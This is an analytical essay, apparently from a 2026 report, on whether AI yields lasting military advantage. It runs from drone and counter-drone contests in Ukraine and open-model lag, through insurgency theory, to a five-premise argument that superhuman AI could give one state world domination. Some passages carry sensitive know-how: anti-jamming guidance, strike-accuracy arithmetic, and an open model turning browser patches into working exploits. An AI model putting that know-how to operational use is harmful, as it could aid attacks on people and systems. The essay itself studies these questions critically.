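On 7 March 2024, the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov documented a Russian drone that trailed an optical fibre about as thin as a hair. The fibre carried the pilot's commands and the video, so the drone had no radio link to jam. According to Molloy, Ukrainians reproduced the design a week later. One Ukrainian company had already built such a drone in 2022, but 500 metres of cable then cost $1,000.

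Ukraine took much longer to match Russia's numbers of fiber-optic drones. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of these drones to August 2024, when Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region. Ukrainian troops there depended on a single supply route, which the drones could watch and attack. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia in Kursk and withdrew in March 2025. Ukrainian drone production did not surge until the middle of that year.

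Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones lasted most of a year, although Ukraine needed only a week to copy one. The lead lasted long enough to affect the Kursk campaign, but how much is less certain because Russia also sent other resources there, including North Korean troops, as CEPA, a Washington research institute, points out.

Ukraine ended Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones by copying them, but jamming still doesn't work against them. In September 2026, Vivdych reported in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. Fibre-optic drones typically had a range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026. Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres, and of Russian efforts to reach 65.

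The counters that work are physical. Soldiers shoot the drones down with shotguns, because hitting something small and fast with a rifle is nearly impossible. In wooded parts of Kursk, the drones had to slow down to keep their fibre-optic cables from snagging, which made them easier targets. Sutea also lists barriers, radar, acoustic sensors and experimental AI detection, but considers none of them a complete answer. Chapple's *Smart Barbed Wire*, published in Russian by Radio Liberty, describes a Ukrainian barrier that cuts the cables. Its developer says it is already on the battlefield, but that claim is weak evidence of how well it works.

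A countered weapon can also become useful again. One of Molloy's interviewees described sending a drone to destroy the enemy's jammer first, so that the other drones could follow. Fibre-optic drones can destroy the jammer before radio-controlled ones are sent in.

Both armies have also learned to avoid drones. Infantry now often attack in groups of three to ten, at night, on foot or on motorcycles. In November 2025, Russian forces in vehicles assaulted the city of Pokrovsk in dense fog, which hid them from drones. But avoiding drones can also mean longer stays at the front. Ukrainian soldiers used to spend about a week there before others replaced them. Some now stay for 90 to 120 days, partly because the journey is so dangerous.

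### AI guidance and jet-powered drones

AI offers another way round jamming, a technique that Grossman and Goldman (2026) explain in *From Data to Victory* called pixel-lock. The pilot flies the drone to a point outside the jammer's range and marks the target in the video. For each new frame, software on the drone scores every patch of the image by how likely it is to show the same target, then steers towards the best match. The drone needs no radio link for the last stretch. Expensive weapons have had pixel-lock since the 1970s, so the main change in Ukraine was that cheap drones could have it too.

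The benefit of pixel-lock depends on what would otherwise stop the drone. Suppose 100 drones attack and jamming makes 70 of them miss. Pixel-lock software that works perfectly without a link would raise hits from 30 to 100. If shotguns and nets stop those 70 drones instead, the same software would add no hits.

AI guidance also works at distances that fibre-optic cables cannot reach. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, describes Ukrainian strike drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres that home in on their targets semi-autonomously, which makes them much harder to jam. Analysts counted 130 strikes by drones in this range class on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026.

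The defender can still shoot these drones down, and might break their lock on a target with smoke or fool them with a decoy. Once a drone loses its link to the pilot, the pilot can't correct its mistakes. Grossman and Goldman also note that an adversary can attack a machine-learning model at every step of building and using it, including through the data it learns from.

A similar contest is under way over Ukraine's cities. Russia attacks them with Shahed drones, which cost about $35,000 each, far less than a Patriot missile. Ukraine has therefore turned to cheaper defences, such as anti-aircraft guns, jamming and small interceptor drones. In February 2024 a Ukrainian unit used a small drone to destroy a fixed-wing drone for the first time. Interceptor drones that cost $1,000 to $5,000 now account for about a third of the Russian air targets Ukraine destroys, according to one of the brigades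 that fly them. Molloy puts the interception rate for Shaheds in May 2026 at 92%.

Russia has meanwhile sent more jet-powered drones, which are faster. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) follows this contest through 2026. In October, *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (Euronews, 2026) reported that Ukraine was stopping more of the jet drones but that interruptions to Starlink, a satellite internet service, threatened its progress. *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026) reports that about a third of the jet drones still got through that month. That is about four times the share of Shaheds that got through in May.

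Over 13 days, Ukraine then showed six ways of shooting the jets down, including a laser, a ground robot and an F-16's cannon. But a presidential adviser said it was too soon to discuss mass production of the laser. As with the fibre-optic drones, showing that a response works takes much less time than producing enough of it.

Molloy reports that drone makers in Ukraine measure innovation in weeks, and that even major changes to long-range drones take only four to six weeks. Most changes are small, however, and some advantages last longer. Fibre-optic control, for example, has resisted jamming for more than two years.

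### How fast does AI spread?

An AI model can spread much faster than a weapon because copying software needs no factory. Open-weight models spread most easily because their developers publish the trained parameters, and anyone with enough computing power can run them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on the same index to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. Most of the leading open models in the comparison were two to six months behind on release.

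Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, finds that the delay has averaged four months since January 2026 across many tests. Barry reports a delay of six to seven months on hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten on private tests. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests may better show how far behind open models are. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

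A few months' delay can still leave a large gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. Closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla, which favours open models, also estimates that open models double theirs every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could instead pull ahead by training on feedback from their users.

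A second-best model may be good enough if it can act before the other side responds. For example, GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that led Barry's hacking comparison, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack.

Distillation is another way for AI to spread. A developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", without needing the teacher's parameters. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a 2023 Stanford project that trained a student to follow instructions for $600. The student was based on a Llama model that had cost $82,000 to train, so the $600 was the cost of adding a skill to an existing model, not of building one from scratch.

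OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. Elbaum calls distillation "a major driver" of the narrowing gap between the best American and Chinese models. On Arena, a public ranking of models, that gap fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in Stanford's 2026 *AI Index*. Chinese companies also do their own research, so it is uncertain how much of the change distillation explains.

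Restricting access to the best American models should widen the gap if Chinese companies have progressed mainly through distillation, but it would achieve less if most of their progress comes from their own research.

Theft could be faster than either route. Someone who stole a model's parameters would have an exact copy, possibly before its release. But the thief would still need enough computing power to run it, and would not automatically get the next version.

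Slow adoption can also cancel a lead of a few months in models, even if nobody copies or steals anything.

### When both sides have more

The balance between attack and defence can change even if both sides improve equally. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens when attacker and defender both invest more.

Suppose tanks can cross a border at ten places, each with room for 100 attacking tanks. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its tanks evenly. The attacker concentrates its tanks, but loses two for every defending tank at the places it attacks.

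| Tanks on each side | Defenders at each crossing | Crossings attacked | Attackers that break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 80 |
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 120 |
| 300 | 30 | 3 | 120 |
| 400 | 40 | 4 | 80 |
| 500 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

As the armies grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can send more tanks through weakly held crossings. Further growth helps the defender, which eventually has enough tanks to hold every crossing. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. A much more detailed model that Stephen Biddle and colleagues built in 1991 shows the same pattern.

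A defense that is sufficient against more tanks may not be sufficient against better ones. The defender reaches a sufficiency point at 500 tanks, when the attacker can't break through with any number of tanks of the same quality because only 100 fit at each crossing. But if better AI lets the attacker lose only 1.5 tanks per defending tank, 125 of its 500 tanks break through.

The same pattern appears in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find some at random. An attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed:

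usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × share the defender misses

If each side finds 10 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has about nine it can use. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, it has nine again, and if both find all 100, it has none. AI that helps both sides equally could therefore make attacks easier for some years and then harder.

The defender may benefit sooner if both sides' AI tools tend to find the same flaws. But the model assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that a flaw stops being dangerous once the defender finds it. The Firefox attacks show that even a published fix doesn't protect people until they install it.

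Missile defence may keep favouring the attacker as the numbers of missiles and interceptors grow. If 4% of missiles get past a pair of interceptors, as in the earlier example, then on average four missiles hit in a raid of 100 and 40 hit in a raid of 1,000, even though the defender has ten times as many interceptors in the larger raid. To prevent this, the defender would have to fill the air so densely that nothing could pass, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that interceptors could do that without getting in each other's way.

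They think defensive drones might manage it, because drones can hover, coordinate closely and attack several targets in turn. Ukraine's 92% interception rate makes a dense defence seem more plausible than it did in 2019. The jet drones show that an attacker can respond with faster weapons as well as larger numbers.

Some people doubt that the balance between offense and defense changes much, because the rate of deaths in war shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths don't measure the balance, since an attack that succeeds easily may kill few people, and two armies that can't break through each other's lines may kill many.

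### Can AI make a lead last longer?

The best argument for a lasting lead is that the leader can use AI to prepare its next innovation before the enemy cancels the current one. Grossman and Goldman describe how this worked for Google, which built new systems for analysing huge amounts of data and had moved on to the next generation by the time an open-source version reached its competitors. Elbaum recommends a similar approach for the Pentagon, which would get early access to the best models and continually adapt them to new battlefield data.

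AI could also predict how the enemy will respond. If Blue expects Red to jam a new drone, then before sending the first one into battle, it can design a version that needs no radio link. But new countermeasures may keep working even if Blue can easily block each known one, as with the attacks on Go programs.

But the follower can use AI as well. Suppose Blue innovates every six months and Red responds in three. If AI makes both sides twice as fast, Blue innovates every three months and Red responds in six weeks, so Blue still has an edge half the time. AI increases that share only if it speeds up Blue's innovation more than Red's response. The follower also benefits from knowing that the weapon works, and can sometimes examine a captured one.

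Which side AI helps more probably depends on which side has to manufacture hardware. Suppose Blue spends two of its six months on design and four on production and training. If AI made design instant, Blue could innovate every four months and would have an edge 75% of the time. But if Red's counter is a software update, AI might also cut Red's response from three months to one, and Blue would have an edge only 25% of the time. AI could instead help Blue more if Blue can send improved guidance software to thousands of drones in a day, while Red might need months to make enough interceptors to stop them.

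## Does winning battles bring political victory?

Even an army that stays ahead of every countermeasure may not get what its government went to war for. American troops won most of their large battles in Vietnam, but the United States withdrew in 1973 without securing the independent, non-communist South Vietnam it had fought for. In Afghanistan, American forces drove the Taliban from power in 2001 and were far better armed for the next 20 years. The Taliban took the country back in August 2021, as the Americans were leaving.

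Better AI would have made these armies better at fighting. Whether it would have changed the results depends on why they lost.

### Unequal stakes

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) explains these defeats by how much each side stands to lose. Insurgents (rebels who fight the government or an occupier) cannot invade a distant power's homeland, so that power's survival is not at risk, even though it occupies theirs. The war is therefore total for the insurgents but limited for the outside power. Even at the peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam were less than a quarter of 1% of the US population. The government could have raised more troops but lacked the political support to send them.

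Insurgents can therefore win by making the war more damaging than the other side's voters or leaders will accept. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the Vietminh, Vietnam's communist-led independence movement, destroyed a French force that made up only 3% of France's troops in Indochina, but the shock of the defeat ended France's willingness to keep fighting. In the Tet offensive of 1968, communist forces suffered very heavy losses, but the attack turned American politics against the war. For the first time, Washington refused a request for more troops, and President Johnson decided not to run again.

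Algeria is Mack's clearest example of a military victory that did not bring political victory. In 1957 French troops destroyed the Algiers network of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement, partly by torture. France gave up Algeria within four years. The torture helped create opposition to the war in France, though Mack thinks the war's burden on the French themselves mattered more.

If Mack is right, AI could help an outside power by reducing its losses. Suppose its voters will accept 10,000 deaths and 2,000 occur each year, so the government can fight for five years. If AI halves the yearly deaths, it can fight for ten years, and if AI halves them again, for 20. Each halving adds more time than the last, but even 20 years is too short if the insurgents can hold out for 30. Voters also care about money and other losses, which AI may not reduce as much.

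### Mismatched strategies

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, doubted that a stronger country always cares less about winning. Britain fought in South Africa in 1899 partly because its leaders thought the sea route to India depended on it, and American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their country's credibility. Unequal stakes also don't explain why some wars between strong and weak sides end quickly, or why weak sides have won more often over time.

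Arreguín-Toft argues that the result depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking its forces, while an indirect strategy aims to destroy its will to fight. The weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, in which small groups avoid pitched battles and wear the enemy down. The strong side's indirect strategy is what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly through violence against civilians.

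If both sides use the same approach, the stronger side usually wins because it has more power. If they use opposite approaches, the weaker side can avoid that power, so the war drags on and the burdens Mack described build up.

To test this, Arreguín-Toft examined wars from 1800 to 1998 in Correlates of War, a widely used dataset. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and included a war if the strong side's total was at least ten times the weak side's. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side.

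| | Same approach | Opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Wars the strong side won | 76% | 37% |
| Average length | 2.7 years | 4.9 years |

The share of wars with opposite approaches also rose, from 6% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22% after 1950.

The pattern rests on few cases. Arreguín-Toft's figures for each period imply that only about 22 of 170 wars had opposite approaches. If he had classified three of the weak side's wins in those wars differently, its share of wins would have fallen from 63% to closer to 50%. Some of his classifications are debatable. Vietnam involved several strategies at once, and he counted it as a war of opposite approaches because he judged that American attacks on guerrillas had decided it. He classified the Boer War of 1899–1902 by its final phase.

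Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, also object that the data mix guerrilla wars with conventional ones, that the power threshold is arbitrary, and that simple percentages can't separate the effect of strategy from that of terrain or type of government.

Under the theory, better AI could still disappoint its owner. In Vietnam, American forces were so good at destroying large enemy units that North Vietnam's leaders, after studying those battles, moved more of their resources into the guerrilla war. If AI helped an army win every open battle, its opponents would have even more reason to avoid open battles.

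### What did the bombing of Iran achieve?

Arreguín-Toft treats bombing an army as a direct attack and bombing a country to break its will as an indirect one. He expects the second kind to fail against a country that defends itself directly, because it takes a long time and tends to harden resistance. From 1965 to 1968, American aircraft bombed North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the war in the South, but the North's leaders never considered changing their aims.

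Arquilla sees the 2026 war with Iran as a similar case and concludes that strategic air power failed again, even with AI. He blames the Air Force's obsession with speed for many of the mistakes. Air strikes hit the school in Minab, nearly two dozen other schools and ten hospitals. An attack on a petroleum facility near Tehran caused oily rain to fall on crowded districts.

Whether the campaign failed depends on its purpose. If the purpose was to destroy weapons, it achieved a good deal, since US forces destroyed much of Iran's air defences. The best argument against Arquilla's verdict is that greatly weakening an enemy can be worthwhile even if it never gives in, because a government may need years to replace lost radars and launchers.

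The results look worse if the purpose was to end the threat from Iran or make its government accept American terms. More than three months after the campaign, President Trump was still considering another major attack, which suggests the first had not settled the dispute. Replacing a government is harder still, because bombing can't install a new one even if it weakens the old one.

The number of targets struck is a poor measure of progress toward any of these aims except the first. The United States had a similar problem in Vietnam, where holding territory meant little and officials measured progress by counting enemy dead. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) explains that units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, and that the totals did not measure the enemy's determination. In a later survey, only 2% of American commanders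 considered the body count a good measure of success. The Pentagon nevertheless used similar measures in Afghanistan.

Gallitelli also retells an old joke about Pentagon officials who fed a computer the numbers of ships, tanks and guns and asked when they would win in Vietnam. They came back after the weekend and found the answer, "You won in 1965." Modern AI could make better use of the same numbers, but an AI planner could perfectly maximise the number of targets destroyed without bringing its government any closer to its political goals.

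### Why did governments start losing to guerrillas?

Lyall and Wilson studied only guerrilla wars, which avoids one of the problems with Arreguín-Toft's data. Their data cover 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They counted a government as the winner if it destroyed the insurgency or the war ended without political concessions.

| Share of wars the government won | Before the First World War | After it |
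|---|---|---|
| Great powers | 81% | 40% |
| Other states | 80% | 33% |

These percentages count compromises as failures, so part of the fall may reflect wars that ended in a deal.

Lyall and Wilson blame much of the change on vehicles. Nineteenth-century armies bought, demanded or stole most of their food from the people around them. This was often brutal, but it kept soldiers in constant contact with local people, from whom they learned the language, the rivalries and who held power. Modern armies bring fuel and spare parts from home and often live on large bases. They have fewer soldiers on foot and learn less about the people, which Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation". Without that knowledge, soldiers punish the innocent along with the guilty, and people who might have stayed neutral turn to the insurgents for protection.

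To test this, the two researchers counted how many soldiers each army had per armoured vehicle in the year before a war. Across 167 wars since 1918, the estimated chance of a government victory was 50% lower for the most mechanised quarter of armies than for the least mechanised quarter, other things being equal. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 7% to 89%. After 1945, governments that used more than 25 helicopters won only four of 32 wars, while other governments won 41 of 103. The helicopter figures are weaker evidence, because governments may send helicopters to wars that are already going badly.

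Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had ten soldiers per armoured vehicle. The 101st Airborne had 68 per vehicle, and its vehicles were mostly unarmoured Humvees. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot, and set up an anonymous telephone line for tips. The 35,000-strong task force that included the 4th sent out about 169 a day, mostly in vehicles. One soldier from the 101st said you can't make contact with people while driving past at 20 or 30 miles an hour.

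Lyall and Wilson judged the 101st more successful but call the comparison suggestive rather than definitive. The 4th was responsible for Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace, where many of his generals lived. One of the researchers had also served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans.

Later evidence casts some doubt on the idea that mechanised armies do worse because they lose information. If these armies can't tell insurgents from civilians, they should probably kill more civilians. *Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl, 2023) found no relationship between mechanisation and civilian killings in data from 1989 to 2016. But vehicles also help soldiers fight, which might reduce civilian killings and hide the effect of lost information.

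If this explanation is right, AI could make things worse or better. A commander who replaces foot patrols with drones may collect far more data and understand less of it. A drone can film a man carrying a bag into a house every evening without revealing that he is taking food to his mother. But Lyall and Wilson also found that governments did worse where people spoke more languages, and good translation software could help patrols talk to the people they meet.

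### The advantage of hiding

Local knowledge also affects who survives an ambush. S. J. Deitchman's *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962) adapts Lanchester's equations to show how guerrillas can defeat a larger and better-armed force. *Winning Probability in an Ambush Engagement* (Kisi and Hirose, 1966) describes how the guerrillas can see the soldiers and aim at them, while the soldiers can only fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are.

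Let G be the number of guerrillas and S the number of soldiers. Each guerrilla hits g soldiers a minute, while the soldiers' fire works like that of artillery firing blind:

dS/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −sSG

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

½sS² − gG = constant

The soldiers win if this is positive, so they need S² to be greater than 2gG / s.

Suppose each guerrilla hits one soldier a minute. Each soldier fires 100 shots a minute, and each guerrilla exposes a tenth of a square metre. If the guerrillas hide in an area of 10,000 square metres, s is 100 × 0.1 / 10,000, or 0.001. Twenty guerrillas can then fight 200 soldiers to a draw.

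| Area the soldiers have to fire into | Soldiers needed to draw with 20 guerrillas |
|---|---|
| 10,000 m² | 200 |
| 2,500 m² | 100 |
| 400 m² | 40 |
| 100 m² | 20 |

Better information can greatly reduce the soldiers' losses. A drone that narrows the guerrillas' possible location from 10,000 square metres to 100 prevents as many losses as 180 extra soldiers would. If the 200 soldiers could see and aim as well as the guerrillas, the square law would apply and the soldiers would lose only about one man.

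Guerrillas gain even more by splitting up. Under the original conditions, a group of five can hold off 100 soldiers, or 20 per guerrilla instead of ten. Deitchman concluded that an army can win by choosing the right weapons, tactics and group sizes, but that winning is extremely hard without far more troops than the guerrillas have. AI that finds ambushers could change that conclusion.

The model assumes that the guerrillas have already decided to attack. But if drones make ambushes suicidal, guerrillas can plant bombs, murder officials at night or wait instead. Safer roads would matter a great deal to the people who use them, but the guerrillas would still be there.

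### When strikes create recruits

Guerrillas who live among civilians are harder to find than ambushers behind a hill, and the army's mistakes can bring them new members. *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard* (Kress and Szechtman, 2009) models this problem using assumptions that favour the government. As Science 2.0's *Counter-Terrorism* explains, the government in the model loses only if the insurgents wipe it out, and the insurgents gain recruits only when the government harms civilians. Voters never tire of the war, so Mack's problem does not arise. Even so, the government in the model can contain the insurgency but can't eliminate it by force.

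A simpler version shows why. Suppose each strike kills one person, a share p of the dead are insurgents, and each civilian death produces c recruits. On average, each strike changes the number of insurgents by

c(1 − p) − p

If a share p of the people killed by strikes are insurgents and each civilian death produces c recruits, the insurgency grows when p is below c / (1 + c). For example, if each civilian death produces two recruits, more than two-thirds of the dead have to be insurgents for the strikes to shrink the insurgency.

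At 50% accuracy, 100 strikes kill 50 insurgents and create 100 new ones. If AI lets the army strike ten times as often with the same accuracy, the insurgency grows ten times as fast. At 90% accuracy, 100 strikes kill 90 insurgents and create 20, so striking more often shrinks the insurgency faster.

But high accuracy is hard to maintain as insurgents become fewer. Suppose that, in an area of a million people, software correctly identifies 99% of insurgents and mistakes only one civilian in 1,000 for an insurgent.

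| Insurgents in the area | Correctly identified | Civilians wrongly identified | Share of those identified who are insurgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | about 1,000 | 83% |
| 2,000 | 1,980 | about 1,000 | 66% |
| 500 | 495 | about 1,000 | 33% |
| 100 | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |

If the army strikes everyone the software identifies as an insurgent, the insurgency stops shrinking at about 2,000 members, because at that size the strikes create as many insurgents as they kill. Better software lowers that level, to about 200 if it wrongly identifies one civilian in 10,000.

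Arresting people can help even more, because police can release someone they arrested by mistake. If only one wrongful arrest in ten produces a recruit, arrests reduce the insurgency as long as more than 9% of the people arrested are insurgents. The insurgency could then shrink to about 100 members instead of 2,000, even with the original software. How the government uses the information can matter more than a tenfold improvement in the software.

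Szechtman suggests that if a government keeps its intelligence good enough to contain the insurgents, they may eventually realise they can't win and accept a political compromise, ending the fighting.

### How some governments won

Governments have defeated at least a third of the insurgencies since the First World War. The Philippine government crushed the Huk rebellion between 1946 and 1951, and Argentina destroyed the ERP, a guerrilla group, between 1973 and 1977.

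Some governments won by taking away the guerrillas' hiding places. In the Caucasus, Chechen fighters attacked Russian columns and then vanished into the beech forests. The Russians eventually cut down so much of the forest that they could bring up heavy artillery and destroy the mountain strongholds. Resistance soon collapsed, but the war had lasted from 1830 to 1859. Networks of drones and sensors might expose fighters in a similar way without the need to clear forests.

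Some governments won by separating guerrillas from the civilians who fed and informed them. During the Boer War, Britain held civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, more than the number of soldiers killed on both sides combined. Lyall and Wilson count the war as a government victory. A government therefore should not want to match the high success rates of the past by whatever means necessary.

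Negotiation has ended some insurgencies too. According to Arreguín-Toft, offers such as amnesty or political reform helped to settle wars including the communist insurgency in Malaya, which he dates as ending in 1957. In Colombia, the M-19 guerrillas gave up their weapons and became a political party.

### Could AI identify, police or persuade people well enough?

If hidden insurgents are the main problem, AI that finds them should change the pattern. The Vietnam War is a partial test of this. Under the Phoenix programme, American and South Vietnamese forces used special intelligence to find and kill leaders of the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South. Arreguín-Toft considers it the most successful American initiative of the war. A Vietnamese foreign minister later admitted that it had "wiped out many of our bases", and many fighters retreated to Cambodia. The United States still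 left. Despite better identification of insurgents, the South Vietnamese government was corrupt, the American public was hostile to the war, and the enemy army in the North was intact.

AI might identify insurgents far more completely than Phoenix did. Egel, Robinson and colleagues predicted in *AI and Irregular Warfare* (2019) that AI would improve intelligence about insurgents but would not revolutionise such wars within a decade. They thought that too few analysts could interpret the data, and that the data would often be scarce or false. Language models have since weakened the first objection, because they can read and translate far more reports than any human staff.

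The second is harder to overcome. Insurgents can leave their phones at home and send messages by courier, and villagers can accuse rivals to settle feuds. People also have to feel safe enough to talk. A veteran writes in War on the Rocks that during a first tour in Afghanistan, civilians could report something only by walking up to the base in daylight. On a second tour, the unit concentrated on gathering information, and tips led it to insurgent financiers and forgers. AI could have sorted those tips faster, but only after villagers had a safer way to send them.

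Policing needs cooperation too, though a government can replace some of it with surveillance. A state that already controls its cities and can put cameras on every street has a much better chance of using AI to suppress an insurgency than a recently arrived foreign army. Lyall and Wilson estimate that being a foreign occupier lowers a state's chance of victory by 59%, and that the chance is 87% lower when insurgents have both outside aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country than when they have neither. Software may locate a commander across the border, but police can't arrest him there unless the neighbouring country consents or the government goes to war with it.

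Mass surveillance may also create new opponents, or make people obey a government they would remove if they could. That obedience may be enough for a ruler who wants nothing more, but it would not be enough for an outside power that wants to leave behind a government able to survive on its own.

Persuasion might bring a more lasting victory. Egel and colleagues blame poorly tailored messages for the American failure to weaken support for the Taliban. AI can write a different message for every village, answer questions in the local dialect and learn which arguments work. But insurgents can use similar software, and a good message may not convince a farmer who expects them to kill him for cooperating.

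The government also has to keep the promises in the message. Under the Strategic Hamlets programme, the South Vietnamese government moved villagers from their homes to fortified settlements and promised them protection and supplies. Corrupt officials stole much of the money and often failed to deliver weapons, and many villagers began to support the Viet Cong. AI could have detected some of the theft by comparing payments with deliveries, but somebody in the government would have had to act on the findings.

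American marines had more success by living in villages and training local volunteers to defend them. The method worked militarily and gave people the protection they needed before they could take sides. But it was slow, and it drew attention to the South Vietnamese government's failure to protect its own people. AI could help small units like these share information and call for help, so that the same number of marines could protect more villages.

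These uses of AI could achieve more than further improvements in fighting. In the invented war between Blue and Red, the population accepts Blue's chosen regime three times in ten. Doubling Blue's capability from 160 to 320 would raise its chance of getting what it wants only from 28% to 29%. If AI instead helped the new regime govern well enough for people to accept it four times in ten, Blue would succeed 38% of the time without winning any more battles.

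## Could superhuman AI remove these limits?

The limits on planning, targeting and production all depend on AI working with the weapons and factories that exist now. Faster planning is still limited by the speed of the jet, and better targeting by the supply of missiles. Superhuman AI might design a faster jet, or a missile that an ordinary car factory could make. The best argument for continuing returns is therefore that an AI that outperforms the best human scientists could invent new weapons and speed up every other kind of research, as well as fight better with the weapons it has.

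### The new-weapons argument

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, is the conclusion of an argument that Aschenbrenner makes in Situational Awareness and that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It has five premises:

1. AI becomes able to do AI research without people, and each generation helps to build a better one.
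2. The country that gets there first soon has much better AI than its rivals.
3. That AI does decades of weapons research in a few years.
4. Some of the new weapons can defeat the rivals' forces at little cost, and the leader can build enough of them in time.
5. The leader stays in control of its AI and uses the weapons, or the threat of them, to keep everyone else behind.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the first premise with an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Ten thousand copies could do as many hours' worth of work as a million people. The overall gain would be much smaller if the copies had similar ideas or had to wait for computing power, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of AI development into one. Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*.

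The second premise depends on a lead in AI producing a larger lead. Amadori and colleagues explain that once AI does the research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so the gap keeps growing. If a shortage of chips or energy slows the leader, its AI might help by designing more efficient chips.

For the third premise, Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the twentieth century's military progress happening in less than ten years. An army would go from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles in another couple, and to stealth aircraft and precise bombs soon after.

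Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the new weapons could include a cyberattack that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with a pulse of energy, and a "fog of war machine" that produces elaborate deceptions. Aschenbrenner adds swarms of tiny drones and millions of missile interceptors. Some of these weapons might threaten a rival's nuclear forces. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow the work, but argues that the leader would not need "godlike" advances to win.

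Under the fifth premise, the advantage would become permanent. Amadori and colleagues describe how the leader could force all other AI programmes to stop by threatening or attacking them. Bostrom calls a world with a single supreme decision-maker a singleton.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, there would be a 33% chance that all five were true. A one-in-three chance of one country dominating the world would still alarm every other government, but it is well short of near certainty. One gap in the argument is how a country would turn an AI lead into a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher (2025), who expect superintelligence soon, list this step in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* as a separate challenge from gaining the lead, and leave open how a country would do it.

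### How many years of research fit into a lead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country can have extremely good AI without being far ahead of its rivals. If we number successive levels of AI capability, a country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The new-weapons argument therefore depends on how large the gap between rivals becomes.

Suppose two countries have equally good weapons and improve them at the same speed. The leader then gets AI that makes its weapons research S times as fast, and the follower gets equally good AI after a delay of L. By then the leader is ahead by

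gap = L × (S − 1)

measured in years of research at the old speed.

| Weapons research becomes | Gap after a 4-month lead in AI | Gap after a 2-year lead in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 4 months | 2 years |
| 10 times as fast | 3 years | 18 years |
| 60 times as fast | almost 20 years | 118 years |

Aschenbrenner's figures are roughly consistent with each other. A century of progress in under a decade is a little more than ten times the normal speed. At that speed, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would produce a technological gap of about nine to 27 years, and Aschenbrenner credits the Coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War. But leads in AI are currently much shorter. Open-weight models lag by an average of four months, which would produce a gap of only three years at the same speed. To turn four months into 20 years, AI would have to make weapons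 research about 60 times as fast.

The leader also has little time, even when the gap in technology is large. In the tenfold case with a four-month lead, the follower develops each of the leader's weapons about three and a half months after the leader does. The leader has to build and use a new weapon within that time, or use it to slow the follower down. Otherwise the follower will soon have the same weapon, though the leader will have a better one by then.

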